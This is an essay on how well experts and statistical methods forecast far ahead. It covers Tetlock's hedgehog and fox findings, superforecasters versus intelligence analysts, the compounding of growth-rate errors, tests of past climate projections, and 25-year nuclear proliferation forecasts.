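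Tetlock used a questionnaire about how people think to sort them into foxes and hedgehogs. Agreeing that indecisive people are annoying to listen to, for instance, counted towards being a hedgehog. Their questionnaire results predicted accuracy better than political ideology, education or experience did. On the scale in the table above, foxes scored 0.015 and hedgehogs scored −0.025, which means the hedgehogs did worse than random guessing.

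Among foxes, specialists forecast better in their own field than dilettantes did, but among hedgehogs, specialists did worse than dilettantes. LeCompte adds that hedgehog specialists were notably weak on Tetlock's long-term questions.

Tetlock explained why in *The Guessing Game*, a WNYC Studios radio interview about the book from around 2006. He said such experts use their knowledge "very selectively to justify increasingly extreme predictions". Someone who knows little about a country soon runs out of reasons for a favourite theory, but a specialist can always find another speech, budget figure or historical parallel that fits it. Each one makes the prediction feel safer. Longer-range questions leave more room for the theory to move the forecast away from the status quo.

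Tetlock's other results make this plausible. When events contradicted their forecasts, hedgehogs changed their minds by 19% of the amount that Bayesian reasoning required, compared with 59% for foxes. When events matched their forecasts, hedgehogs changed their minds by 80% of the required amount and foxes by 60%. A person who updates as the hedgehogs did will grow more confident over a career even if the evidence is evenly balanced.

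Detail can also mislead people who have no favourite theory. In one exercise, Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, then split the question into detailed scenarios with different election results, referendum results and economic conditions. Their probabilities had added up to 1 for the simple question, but now added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for foxes. Imagining each scenario in detail made it seem more likely, and the effect was stronger for experts than for dilettantes. Even after the foxes adjusted their answers to add up to 1 again, their accuracy had fallen to the hedgehogs' level. Vivid and correct detail may therefore make forecasters too confident in their own long-range forecasts.

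### Objections to the hedgehog result

Hedgehogs defended their records in several ways, and Tetlock tested many of these defences. Some argued that bold forecasters deserve extra credit for being right when others hedge. Others said that they had nearly been right, or had made the safer mistake. Tetlock adjusted the scores for each complaint, and only implausibly generous adjustments closed the gap. Some hedgehogs also protested that the questions covered periods too short for the large trends they understood. But their theories contradicted each other, so at most a few of them could be right about the long run.

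People remember the few hedgehogs who were right. Tetlock told WNYC Studios that a list of the most far-sighted predictions of the past fifty years would contain a disproportionate number of hedgehogs. Winston Churchill, for example, saw very early that Britain could not live alongside Nazi Germany, but he was just as certain that India should not govern itself, and once compared Gandhi to Hitler.

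The economist John Cochrane, replying to Gardner and Tetlock, defended hedgehogs. Tetlock asked experts what would happen, but economists mostly study what would happen *if* a government raised a tax or fixed a price, and Cochrane thinks a few firm principles answer such questions better than a mixture of perspectives. His example is Milton Friedman, who argued in 1968 that continued inflation would not keep unemployment down. Gardner and Tetlock answered in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that the book and a later symposium had already considered each of Cochrane's defences. One famous success is also weak evidence, for the same reasons that correctly predicting one crash is. But the distinction between conditional and unconditional forecasts matters here, because many long-range forecasts depend on a conditional claim such as "if batteries become cheap enough,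 households will leave the grid".

The weak point in the evidence is that nobody measured how much detail each expert knew. Tetlock compared people inside and outside their fields, and those conditions differ in more than knowledge. Specialists also have a professional interest in their subject seeming eventful. Tetlock and colleagues later proposed that experts on nuclear proliferation would see a high risk of proliferation, and experts on identity politics a high risk of border conflict, partly because such risks make their own work important. That would produce the same excess of predicted change even if knowing more facts had no effect. There is strong evidence that hedgehogs forecast worse, but the claim that knowledge itself makes them worse is a reasonable guess.

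Averaging hedgehogs' forecasts shows that they do know something useful. The average hedgehog forecast beat about 95% of individual hedgehogs and was roughly as accurate as the average fox forecast, because extreme errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Adrian Tschoegl, who spent six years forecasting the Japanese economy for a Swiss bank, suggests that clients average the forecasts of four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog, which a reader with only one hedgehog's book can't do.

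The specialists knew their subject, but Open Philanthropy thinks that very few of them had trained in calibration before they took part. They also answered the survey anonymously and probably in a hurry. Their work gave them little feedback, since political predictions take years to resolve and pundits seldom state them precisely enough to be proved wrong.

### Superforecasters and intelligence analysts

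Tetlock's experts had no skilled amateur forecasters to compete against, but the Good Judgment Project produced some. A much-repeated claim, as worded in a summary of Tetlock's 2015 talk *Superforecasting*, is that amateur superforecasters did 30% better than professional intelligence officers with access to classified information. If true, this would be strong evidence against the value of detail, because the officers had everything the amateurs had, plus secret reports.

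The analysts' forecasts came from a prediction market on the US intelligence community's classified network. Traders in such a market buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents on a one-dollar contract implies a probability of about 60%. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, report that about 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts on the classified market, using points instead of money.

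*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Leech and Yagudin, 2022) traces the history of the claim. Its usual source is an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein and colleagues, who compared the analysts' market with the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions. The project's best method scored 0.15 and the market scored 0.23 (lower is better), a difference of about 35%. A newspaper columnist had already printed the 30% figure in November 2013, apparently from a leak, when the questions in Goldstein's comparison still had six months to run.

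The comparison has several faults. The winning forecasts combined predictions from thousands of ordinary participants and a few dozen superforecasters. A representative of Good Judgment Inc., the project's commercial successor, confirmed that the paper had no superforecaster-only group. Leech and Yagudin corrected their article after a reader pointed this out.

The two sides also combined their forecasts differently. The project's method gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1. The analysts had only a prediction market with few traders. Goldstein and colleagues found that a prediction market run by the Good Judgment Project did about as well as the analysts' market. A plain average of the project's forecasters did notably worse than the analysts. Most of the famous gap may therefore come from how the forecasts were combined, though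 nobody has tested this by applying the project's method to the analysts' forecasts.

Outsiders also don't know whether the analysts were forecasting in their own fields. The analysts chose which questions to answer, so an expert on the Horn of Africa could have been forecasting the value of the rouble. This alone makes the result poor evidence about specialists.

Two prediction markets performed about equally, although only one could draw on classified reports. Either the classified information rarely mattered for these questions, or the analysts gave it too much weight. Experiments have found that people tend to trust information more when they believe it is secret.

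Stastny and Lehner (2018) made a second comparison within the intelligence community in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*. They took 99 forecasts from 41 written reports and posted the same questions on the analysts' market. The reports used words such as "likely", so experienced analysts who had not traded on those questions translated the words into probabilities. According to Samotin and colleagues, the market was more accurate than the reports.

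The translation is a weak point, because average Brier scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362 depending on the translator. A critic found that the translators who forecast well also translated more accurately, so the reports may have been better than their scores suggested. But the report writers and traders came from the same profession, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain any real gap. Pooling many opinions probably helped the market. The report writers also lacked practice with probabilities and had no scores to learn from. Some had a reason to avoid both. Samotin and colleagues note that many analysts reportedly fear numerical estimates would count against them in performance reviews.

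### Health professionals and trained forecasters

A fair comparison would give a crowd of specialists and a crowd of skilled generalists the same questions and combine each crowd's answers in the same way. Leech and Yagudin searched for such studies and found surprisingly few. In most of the studies they found, the experts had aims other than accuracy or were too few to produce a good combined forecast.

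Medicine was the exception. The best study in their review found that health professionals and forecasters performed about equally well. Only an unpublished extension of a study by Sell and colleagues compared a crowd of health professionals with a crowd of forecasters. The forecasters did about 3% better, which is too small a difference to matter when choosing between them.

If the health professionals had less practice with probabilities than the generalist forecasters, it reduced their accuracy very little. The generalists' lack of medical training did not measurably reduce their accuracy, perhaps because an outsider can look up much of the information needed for a short-range health question.

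Leech and Yagudin suspect that the bar for becoming a top forecaster is low enough for an expert to reach with some basic training and a willingness to forecast regularly, though they give this only a 33% chance of being right. If they are right, a few months of practice may help a specialist who forecasts badly more than another decade of study would.

### When detail helps

Weather forecasters and expert bridge players are among the best-calibrated groups studied. Weather forecasters make explicit predictions and soon find out whether they were right, so they learn which details matter. Even they lose most of their accuracy beyond a few days. Pundits get slower feedback and explain much of it away. A hedgehog, for example, may decide that a failed prediction was merely early, and so learn nothing from it.

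Technical detail also stays useful for longer when the causes behind it are stable. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of structural engineers, who can't say when a particular house will slide down a hill but can say how the risk depends on the slope, the soil and the depth of the foundations. In the same paper, specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons but not at predicting which borders would move. Building a bomb takes years and requires particular materials and equipment, while the causes of a secession are harder to identify.

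Finally, the question has to be close to what the specialist knows. Cochrane remarks that a researcher who studies tornado physics is the wrong person to ask whether it will rain at the weekend. Leech and Yagudin suggest that expertise may help more in technically complex subjects such as machine learning, where a forecaster has to understand the trends before extending them, but they give this only a 40% probability.

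A forecast of next year's battery price meets all three conditions. Prices come out regularly, manufacturing costs change for reasons that specialists understand, and the question falls within their field. The forecast about houses in 2056 meets them only in part. It depends on batteries, but also on electricity tariffs, building rules and what households will put up with, and no feedback will arrive for thirty years. An author who knows batteries thoroughly has earned some trust on the battery part of that forecast, but very little on the other parts.

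## Which mistakes about the present grow with time

Even in the battery part of the solar forecast, some mistakes would matter far more than others by 2056. If the author overstates today's battery price by 20%, that error will still make the forecast price 20% too high in 2056. But a mistake about how fast prices fall compounds every year, and the author put the yearly fall at nearly twice the true figure. If prices really fall by 10% a year and the author says 19%, the forecast price for 2056 will be about one twenty-fourth of what the correct rate implies.

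### How the errors add up

Many quantities in long-range forecasts grow or shrink by a roughly constant percentage each year. Errors in forecasting them are easiest to follow in natural logarithms, because multiplying a quantity by a given factor always adds the same amount to its logarithm. Multiplying by 1.2 adds 0.18, and multiplying by 2.7 adds 1.0.

Suppose the logarithm of a quantity changes by g each year, apart from random shocks such as a shortage of lithium. After h years,

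log of actual value = log of today's true level + h × g + the yearly shocks

The forecaster has only estimates of today's level and of g, and can't foresee the shocks:

log of forecast = log of estimated level + h × estimated g

Subtracting the first line from the second, and counting a shock as positive if it pushes the actual value below the forecast, gives

error after h years = level error + h × growth-rate error + accumulated shocks

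Only the effect of a growth-rate error increases in proportion to the forecast horizon. The table compares a 20% error in today's level, a growth-rate error of 0.05 a year, and yearly shocks with a typical size of 0.1. All the figures are in log terms.

| Years ahead | From the level error | From the growth-rate error | Typical accumulated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
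| 10 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 0.18 | 1.50 | 0.55 |

The growth-rate error exceeds the level error after about four years. It makes the forecast wrong by a factor of 2.7 after twenty years and 4.5 after thirty. The error from shocks grows more slowly, in proportion to the square root of the horizon, because good and bad years partly cancel.

### How well anyone can know a growth rate

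Even careful people make growth-rate errors as large as 0.05 a year when they have only a few years of data. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. From each past year, they projected forward the average rate of change over the previous five years. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, looking up to twenty years ahead.

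They took the current cost as known, which removes the level error. If a forecaster estimates the rate from m yearly changes, then, apart from a correction that matters only when m is small,

expected squared error = variance of the yearly shocks × (h + h²/m)

The h term in the brackets comes from accumulated shocks, and the h²/m term comes from error in the estimated rate. The rate error therefore becomes the larger of the two once the horizon is longer than the record used to estimate the rate. With a record of five yearly changes, it accounts for a sixth of the squared error one year ahead and four fifths twenty years ahead. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for shocks that tend to carry over from one year to the next, the real forecast errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts.

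Their data also suggest that the numbers in the table are realistic. Technologies that improved faster had larger shocks, and the line they fitted implies yearly shocks of about 0.1 for a technology whose cost falls by 10% a year. An estimate of that technology's rate from four yearly changes will typically be off by 0.1/√4 = 0.05. With 25 yearly changes, the typical error is 0.02, provided the underlying rate stays the same.

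Farmer and Lafond used no information about how any of the technologies worked. Someone who knew the price history could have made their solar forecasts without knowing what a solar cell is. But their choice of technologies makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The 13 they dropped, including nuclear power and crude oil, showed no significant improvement across the whole record, and a forecaster partway through that record couldn't have known which ones to drop.

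An error about the current level matters more when the forecast is a date. If a forecaster predicts when a cost will reach a target, a 20% mistake about today's cost moves the date by 0.18 divided by the yearly rate of change. At the rates in Farmer and Lafond's data, the date moves by about four months for transistors, just under two years for solar modules and nine years for milk.

### What a wrong level reveals about the forecast

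The same arithmetic can answer the engineer's question about how closely an author's mistakes today should go with the error in the long-range forecast. Imagine many authors, each forecasting a different quantity. Their level errors have a standard deviation of 0.18, their growth-rate errors 0.05 and the yearly shocks 0.1, and all of these are independent of one another. The variance of the error after twenty years is

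0.18² + (20 × 0.05)² + 20 × 0.1² = 0.03 + 1.00 + 0.20 = 1.23

The standard deviation is the square root of this, 1.11. The level error is added unchanged to the twenty-year error and doesn't affect its other components, so the correlation between the two is 0.18/1.11, or about 0.16. The level error accounts for under 3% of the variance, while the growth-rate error accounts for about 81%.

A forecast's error after one year correlates with its error after twenty years at only about 0.39. The one-year error has a variance of 0.18² + 0.05² + 0.1² = 0.045, and nearly three quarters of that comes from the level error, so it mostly reflects how well the author knew the starting point. By the fifth year the growth-rate error has had time to accumulate, and the correlation with the twenty-year error rises to about 0.79. These figures compare early and late errors in the same forecast. An author's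 one-year record on other subjects would presumably be less informative.

The correlation of 0.16 between the level error and the twenty-year error assumes that authors' level errors are unrelated to their growth-rate errors. If authors who overstate today's level also tend to overstate its growth, so that the two errors correlate at 0.5, that correlation rises to about 0.57.

If errors in the level and the growth rate are independent, an engineer who finds a mistake in the level can correct it and trust the rest of the forecast as much as before. If the errors correlate at 0.5, an author who overstates the level by 20% will on average overstate the growth rate by 0.025 a year. Even after correcting the level, the engineer should then expect the twenty-year forecast to be too high by a factor of about 1.6.

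The dispute over factual mistakes therefore depends largely on whether people who misstate levels also misjudge rates and mechanisms. There are reasons to think they often do. An enthusiast for batteries may exaggerate both their present quality and their rate of improvement, and a careless author probably takes both figures from the same bad source. A mistake about the level can also cause one about the rate, if the author calculates the rate from the level. Suppose an author knows what a battery cost five years ago, overstates today's price by 20% and calculates the yearly change from the two prices. The mistake is 0.18 in natural logarithms, and spread over five years it adds 0.036 to the estimated yearly rate. After twenty years the forecast is out by 0.18 + 20 × 0.036 = 0.90, a factor of 2.5. If the author had compared today's price with one from thirty years ago, the forecast would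 be out by a factor of only 1.4.

However, looking up a price is a different skill from judging how long a trend will last. The Good Judgment Project's quizzes suggest that people who know one set of facts tend to know another, but the quizzes did not test levels and rates separately. A correlation of 0.5 between level and rate errors is therefore an assumption rather than a measured figure.

The correlations above take account of the direction of each error, so a reader who notices only the size of an author's mistake learns less from it. If all the errors follow bell curves, the size of the level error correlates with the size of the twenty-year error at only about 0.02 when level and rate errors are independent, and at about 0.30 when they correlate at 0.5. Carelessness could strengthen the correlation between sizes, because a careless author may make large errors of both kinds even if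 they point in different directions.

### When the present rate is correct but misleading

An author can also state the current growth rate correctly and still base a forecast on the wrong rate, because the rate depends on the period measured. Makridakis (1995), in *Forecasting accuracy and system complexity*, plotted the inflation-adjusted price of copper over four periods. The price was falling over a little more than two years, roughly constant over fourteen years, and rising over about 45 years, but it had been falling since 1800. All four descriptions are accurate, but they lead to different forecasts.

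The same problem arises with Paris temperatures, which rose by 0.016 degrees a year from 1851 to 1992. The rate was 0.005 degrees a year up to 1920 and 0.028 afterwards. Over the next fifty years, these three rates would give rises of about 0.8, 0.25 and 1.4 degrees respectively. To choose between them, a forecaster needs a view on what caused the warming. Possible causes include greenhouse gases, a natural cycle and the growth of the city around the thermometer.

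A forecast based on a correct recent rate can still be badly wrong, as the price of oil shows. According to Makridakis, the price rose from $3.40 a barrel in 1972 to $31.80 in 1981, after a cartel of producers cut supply. Someone who projected that rate from 1981 would have expected about $800 a barrel by 1994. By then the inflation-adjusted price was back to about its 1973 level. That forecaster would have had every price up to 1981 right but the mechanism wrong, since high prices reduced demand and the cartel couldn't hold its members' production down.

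Batteries could have a similar problem if their price approaches the cost of the raw materials. Suppose the materials make up 30% of today's price and never get cheaper. The price can then fall 10% a year for only about eleven years, and a forecast that extends the decline to thirty years will be at least seven times too low.

Changes like these are common enough to make statistical models' error margins too narrow. Makridakis describes a test of intervals that should have contained the actual value 95% of the time. They missed it 17% of the time one period ahead and 26% of the time six periods ahead. The intervals depended on the past pattern continuing, and it often didn't.

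### Starting points that fade and starting points that explode

In the model of steady growth, the level error stays the same size for ever. Other systems enlarge it or erase it.

In weather forecasting, a small error in measuring today's atmosphere makes tomorrow's forecast slightly wrong and the next day's more so. This is called the "butterfly effect", after the idea that a butterfly's wings could alter the weather some time later. If an error of 0.1 degrees doubled every two days, it would reach 3.2 degrees after ten days. Halving the original error, perhaps by building many more weather stations, would extend the useful forecast by only two days. Makridakis recalls that beyond two or three days, early computer models, however large, did no better than quoting the average weather for the time of year.

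Some mistakes about the present shrink with time. Makridakis takes as his motto a remark by Edward Lorenz, one of the founders of chaos theory, that we might struggle to forecast the temperature of a cup of coffee a minute ahead but should find it easy an hour ahead, when the coffee will be close to room temperature. If the gap between the coffee's temperature and the room's halves every ten minutes, a ten-degree error about the coffee's present temperature makes the hour-ahead forecast wrong by less than 0.2 degrees, while a ten-degree error about the room's temperature makes it wrong by 9.8 degrees.

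The coffee's temperature in one minute depends mainly on how hot it is now, but its temperature in an hour depends mainly on the room's. An author's knowledge of the coffee's current temperature is therefore the wrong basis for judging their one-hour forecast.

Long-run climate averages are more like the coffee. The average temperature of the 2050s depends on how much heat the atmosphere traps and how quickly the ocean absorbs it, and hardly at all on today's weather, so a model can be useless for a particular day next month and still be useful for a decade far in the future. It can even predict warming better over thirty years than over ten, because natural ups and downs may hide a small amount of warming but not a large one.

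### Testing old climate projections

Climate projections are among the few long-range forecasts that researchers can now score cleanly. For *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues searched for old papers that projected both global temperature and the gases that drive it. They found 14 projections in 11 papers published between 1970 and 1993, and added three from the first reports of the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They compared each projection with measured temperatures from its publication until 2017, or until the projection ended, so the horizons ran from 16 to 40 years. The models did not start from the measured state of the atmosphere and ocean on a particular day.

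Of the 17 projections, 10 matched the observed rate of warming to within the margin of error. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

A projection can fail this test because its physics is wrong or because it assumes the wrong emissions. Hausfather and colleagues separated the two by looking at warming relative to forcing, the change that things like carbon dioxide cause in the balance between the energy the Earth receives and loses. On this measure, a model whose forcing grows too fast still passes if its temperature responds correctly to that forcing. Of the 17 projections, 14 matched the observations this way.

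The best-known case is the middle scenario that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988, which overstated subsequent warming by about 54%. Its forcing grew 27% faster than the real forcing, mainly because it included too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of gases that includes old refrigerants. Hausfather and colleagues attribute much of the excess warming to this. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, which suggests that the model's physics, chance and measurement account for an overstatement of about 21%. The models give air temperature everywhere, while the records use water temperature over the oceans. This makes the models look about 7% too warm, and the rest of the 21% is within the margin of error.

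Several early climate projections from the 1970s, including J. Murray Mitchell's and Syukuro Manabe's from 1970, assumed that the atmosphere adjusts immediately to extra forcing, ignoring the time the ocean takes to warm. They therefore projected too much warming for a given amount of forcing. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low. The two mistakes roughly cancelled, so the projected temperatures were about right.

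Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than forecasting no change. The table adds a 1971 projection by Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider, whose model was unusually insensitive to carbon dioxide, and one from the first IPCC report in 1990.

| Projection | Skill at projecting temperature | Skill after allowing for forcing |
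|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Manabe, 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Hansen, 1988, middle scenario | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Mitchell's model ranks far above Hansen's on forecast temperatures alone, but far below it on physics. The margins of error are wide, especially for Mitchell, but the contrast is still a reason not to infer good understanding from one good result. The average skill score across all 17 projections was 0.69 on both measures.

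The projections from the 1970s stand out for correctly forecasting warming when scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades. Extending that trend would have meant forecasting more cooling. The models were based instead on how carbon dioxide traps heat, which in this case was a better guide than the recent trend.

It would be unwise to expect similar success in most other fields. Global average temperature responds almost in proportion to forcing, and the underlying physics doesn't change. Hausfather and colleagues point out that nobody can expect climate modellers to predict emissions accurately, because emissions depend on technology, economic growth and human choices. A forecast about houses in 2056 depends on these factors too.

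### Whether the best model stays the best

A group of climate models can be trustworthy even if no one can tell which of them is the most trustworthy. Reifen and Toumi (2009), in *Climate projections*, tested 17 newer models, the ones used for the IPCC's 2007 report. They ranked the models by how closely they matched the temperatures of one twenty-year period, such as 1900 to 1919, and checked how the best ones did in the next, 1920 to 1939. They repeated the test, moving both periods forward a year each time, until they reached the end of the century.

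The models that fitted one period best did no better in the next. For global temperature, groups chosen for their past accuracy had slightly larger errors than groups of the same size chosen at random. On average, 62% of the top eight models dropped out of the top eight by the following period. If the 17 models were ranked at random, 9 out of 17, or 53%, would be expected to drop out. The share that dropped out was 59% with thirty-year periods and 46% with ten-year periods.

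The differences from 53% are probably not meaningful, because a century contains only five separate twenty-year periods. The models were also very similar, as the Good Judgment Project's volunteers were, which made them hard to rank. The models' developers had already seen the twentieth-century temperatures, so a close match may partly reflect adjustments to fit them.

Reifen and Toumi suspect that the important processes change over time. When melting sea ice matters most, the models that simulate ice well are the most accurate. If the Pacific warming pattern known as El Niño dominates the next period, the most accurate models are those that simulate the tropics well. Human specialists may have the same problem, since the details that mattered in one decade may not matter in the next. Reifen and Toumi still think that agreement with the past gives grounds for confidence in a model. They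 advise averaging all the models, which did about as well as the best selected groups.

Otto, Ferro and colleagues (2013) argue in *On judging the credibility of climate predictions* that success on one problem can justify trust on another, even a dissimilar one, because past performance can set a bound on how much to trust a new prediction. For example, someone who judges a thirty-year forecast to be harder than the ten-year forecasts a model has already made should expect its errors to be at least as large as the errors in those forecasts. The argument depends on a judgment about which problem is harder, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

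### Forecasting competitions

Business and economic data allow a much larger test, though at shorter horizons. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reports a competition between 24 statistical methods on up to 1,001 real data series, such as company sales, industrial output and population figures. Experts in each method saw the early part of a series and forecast the rest, which covered 18 months for monthly data, two years for quarterly data and six years for yearly data.

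Such methods need only past data, so their closest equivalent to getting the details right is fitting that data closely. According to Makridakis's 1995 article, fit correlated with forecasting accuracy at only about 0.2 for the first three periods ahead, which is 4% of the variance. The correlation fell to about 0.1 by the fifth period and to zero by the twelfth. In the 1982 competition, only monthly forecasts ran to twelve periods, so the twelfth period was one year ahead.

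The main reason is that past data contain noise as well as patterns. A curve with enough bends can pass through every past point, but its bends follow the noise, and there is no reason to expect them to continue. Simple methods ignore most of the noise, and in the competitions they usually did at least as well as complicated ones. An author who explains every past movement in battery prices may also be fitting noise.

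It is less clear from the competitions whether a method that wins at short horizons also wins at longer ones. Makridakis argued that it often doesn't, because different features of the data matter at different horizons. A forecast for next week or next month depends heavily on the time of year, while a long-term forecast depends on the trend. If he is right, a method that handles seasonal patterns well would be accurate in the short term, but that accuracy would not be evidence about its long-term forecasts.

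In 1982, by contrast, Makridakis and colleagues found that tuning a standard method separately for each horizon from one to eighteen periods did no better than tuning it once for the next period and using that version throughout. But Makridakis (1990), in *Sliding Simulation*, beat the competition's best method by a large margin on 111 of the series, using an approach that selected a method separately for each horizon. That approach also chose among several methods by their accuracy on data not used to fit them, so it's impossible to tell how much of the gain came from treating the horizons separately. Both results cover horizons far shorter than ten years.

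Success in one competition sometimes carried over to others. In *Forecasting in social settings*, Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020) ran leading methods from three competitions on the data from all three. Theta, which won the competition published in 2000, was less competitive on the other two datasets. The runner-up in the 2018 competition was the most accurate on nearly every measure in all three, though a plain average of two standard methods was almost as good on one of the datasets. The newer methods had an advantage because their designers could learn from the earlier competitions.

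A good short-range record can also come from inertia alone. *Innocents in the Forest*, a 1990 article by Pant and Starbuck, points out that when a quantity changes slowly, extending a straight line predicts the near future well, but it is also easy to draw false conclusions about causes. Someone who expects next year's fall in battery prices to match last year's will often be nearly right until prices stop falling, even if their theory of why prices fall is completely wrong.

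## How accuracy declines with the horizon

Elections, wars and coups rarely follow a steady trend, so researchers can't use a growth rate to calculate how quickly forecasts of them should lose accuracy. They have to collect forecasts and score them once the outcomes are known. Thousands of political forecasts have been scored for horizons of up to five years, but the evidence for 25-year horizons comes mainly from one small study.

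### From one year to five

When Open Philanthropy re-examined the figures in Tetlock's 2005 book on political experts, it found a smaller decline in accuracy from short-term to long-term forecasts than it had expected. The short-term forecasts looked one or two years ahead and the long-term ones mostly three to five. The study has a reputation for showing that experts cannot foresee events more than about five years ahead, partly because Tetlock later wrote that their accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". The table converts the book's figures into more familiar units.

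| Forecasts | Typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency | Share of the variation in outcomes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the expert's field, short-term | 15 points | 16% |
| Inside the expert's field, long-term | 16 points | 13% |
| Outside the expert's field, short-term | 15 points | 14% |
| Outside the expert's field, long-term | 14 points | 13% |

At longer horizons, experts lost about a fifth of their predictive power inside their own field and less outside it, where their calibration improved slightly. This gentle decline is not very encouraging, because experts barely beat random guessing overall and so had little accuracy to lose.

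About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters in the Good Judgment Project did roughly no better than guessing, while superforecasters did much better and were about as accurate as they were at 125 days. These results come from an unpublished report by the project, which Open Philanthropy describes. The report measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Kokotajlo cites a similar result, that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead.

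Open Philanthropy thinks these figures are at least compatible with a fairly slow decline over longer horizons. The figures are weak evidence for that, though, because only questions that stayed open for more than a year can supply a forecast made 375 days early, and the project had few of those. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, analysed 888,328 of the project's forecasts, made on average 76 days before the question closed. They warn that the data can't describe forecasts that look several years ahead. A 25-year horizon is about 24 times as long as 375 days.

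### The 25-year test

While collecting forecasts for the 2005 book, Tetlock also asked some experts to look 10 and 25 years ahead. This was a side project, because few people expected anyone to show skill over such long periods. The last 25-year forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock and colleagues then scored them.

Thirteen people answered in 1988, including four specialists in nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries. Another 34 answered in 1997, including 11 proliferation specialists and nine specialists in secession and border disputes. On each topic, everyone who didn't specialize in it counted as a generalist, though all were highly educated and some specialized in the other topic.

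In both years, forecasters gave the probability that each of 21 possible nuclear powers would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons, backed by at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged 40 possible border changes, such as a region breaking away from Sudan or the border moving between Russia and Ukraine. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Nine of the 40 border changes happened.

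The table compares their Brier scores (lower is better) with those of two baselines: always forecasting no change, and forecasting the true base rate for each period, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Topic and horizon | Specialists | Generalists | True base rate | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Proliferation, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
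| Proliferation, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Over all three horizons, proliferation specialists averaged 0.034 and generalists 0.057. On borders, specialists averaged 0.097 and generalists 0.092, a difference that could be due to chance. Even at 25 years, both groups beat both baselines on both topics, though they only narrowly beat the true base rate on borders.

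When the proliferation specialists put the chance of a country going nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists, so their advantage did not come from predicting proliferation everywhere. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), a reply to commentators on the study, lists the average 25-year forecasts by country. Specialists put the chance at 71% to 75% for India, Pakistan and North Korea, while generalists put it at 51% to 54%. The specialists' worst mistake was Iran, at 52%.

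Tetlock and colleagues didn't measure what the specialists knew. They would have liked to use something like a medical board exam, but had to rely on participants' own descriptions of their work. In 1988, people counted as specialists if they said that a good portion of their career had involved nuclear weapons or proliferation. In 1997, participants rated their own expertise from 1 to 5 and were asked to choose 4 or 5 only if they had written on the subject. The study therefore shows that people who worked on proliferation forecast it better, but it can't show whether those who knew more technical facts about it did better than those who knew fewer.

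The forecasters also worked fast, at about one country a minute, and had to choose from eleven probabilities, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. Anyone who thought a risk was 3% had to enter zero, and 65% of all answers were zeros. This rounding probably hid some skill. When Friedman and colleagues rounded superforecasters' probabilities to seven equally spaced values, the Brier score on a typical question got about 10% worse.

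### Does an early advantage last?

The Brier score rose by 0.005 a year on borders and 0.002 a year on proliferation, so error grew about two and a half times as fast on borders. Some increase is automatic, because more events happen in 25 years than in five, which raises the uncertainty term in the Brier score. But this doesn't explain the difference between the topics, because the score for the baseline forecast, which uses the true base rate, worsened by about 0.08 on both between 5 and 25 years.

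AUC shows a similar pattern. On proliferation, it fell from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25 for specialists, and from 0.93 to 0.89 for generalists. On borders, it fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

These results fit Tetlock and colleagues' hypothesis that accuracy falls more slowly for specialists with an early advantage, perhaps because they understand causes that will still operate decades later. If the hypothesis is right, a reader could place more trust in specialists' 25-year forecasts in fields where specialists beat generalists over five years.

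Specialists had an early advantage on proliferation, where accuracy fell slowly, and none on borders, where it fell fast. Two topics are far too few to establish that an early advantage is linked to a slower decline. Even if the two were unrelated, the topic with the early advantage would have had the slower decline half the time. The topics also differ in many other ways that could explain the result.

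Comparing specialists with generalists on proliferation alone is more informative, because both groups answered the same questions. The specialists' lead widened as the horizon lengthened. However, the model in the 2023 paper estimates a single rate of decline for both groups, so it doesn't test whether the specialists' accuracy fell more slowly.

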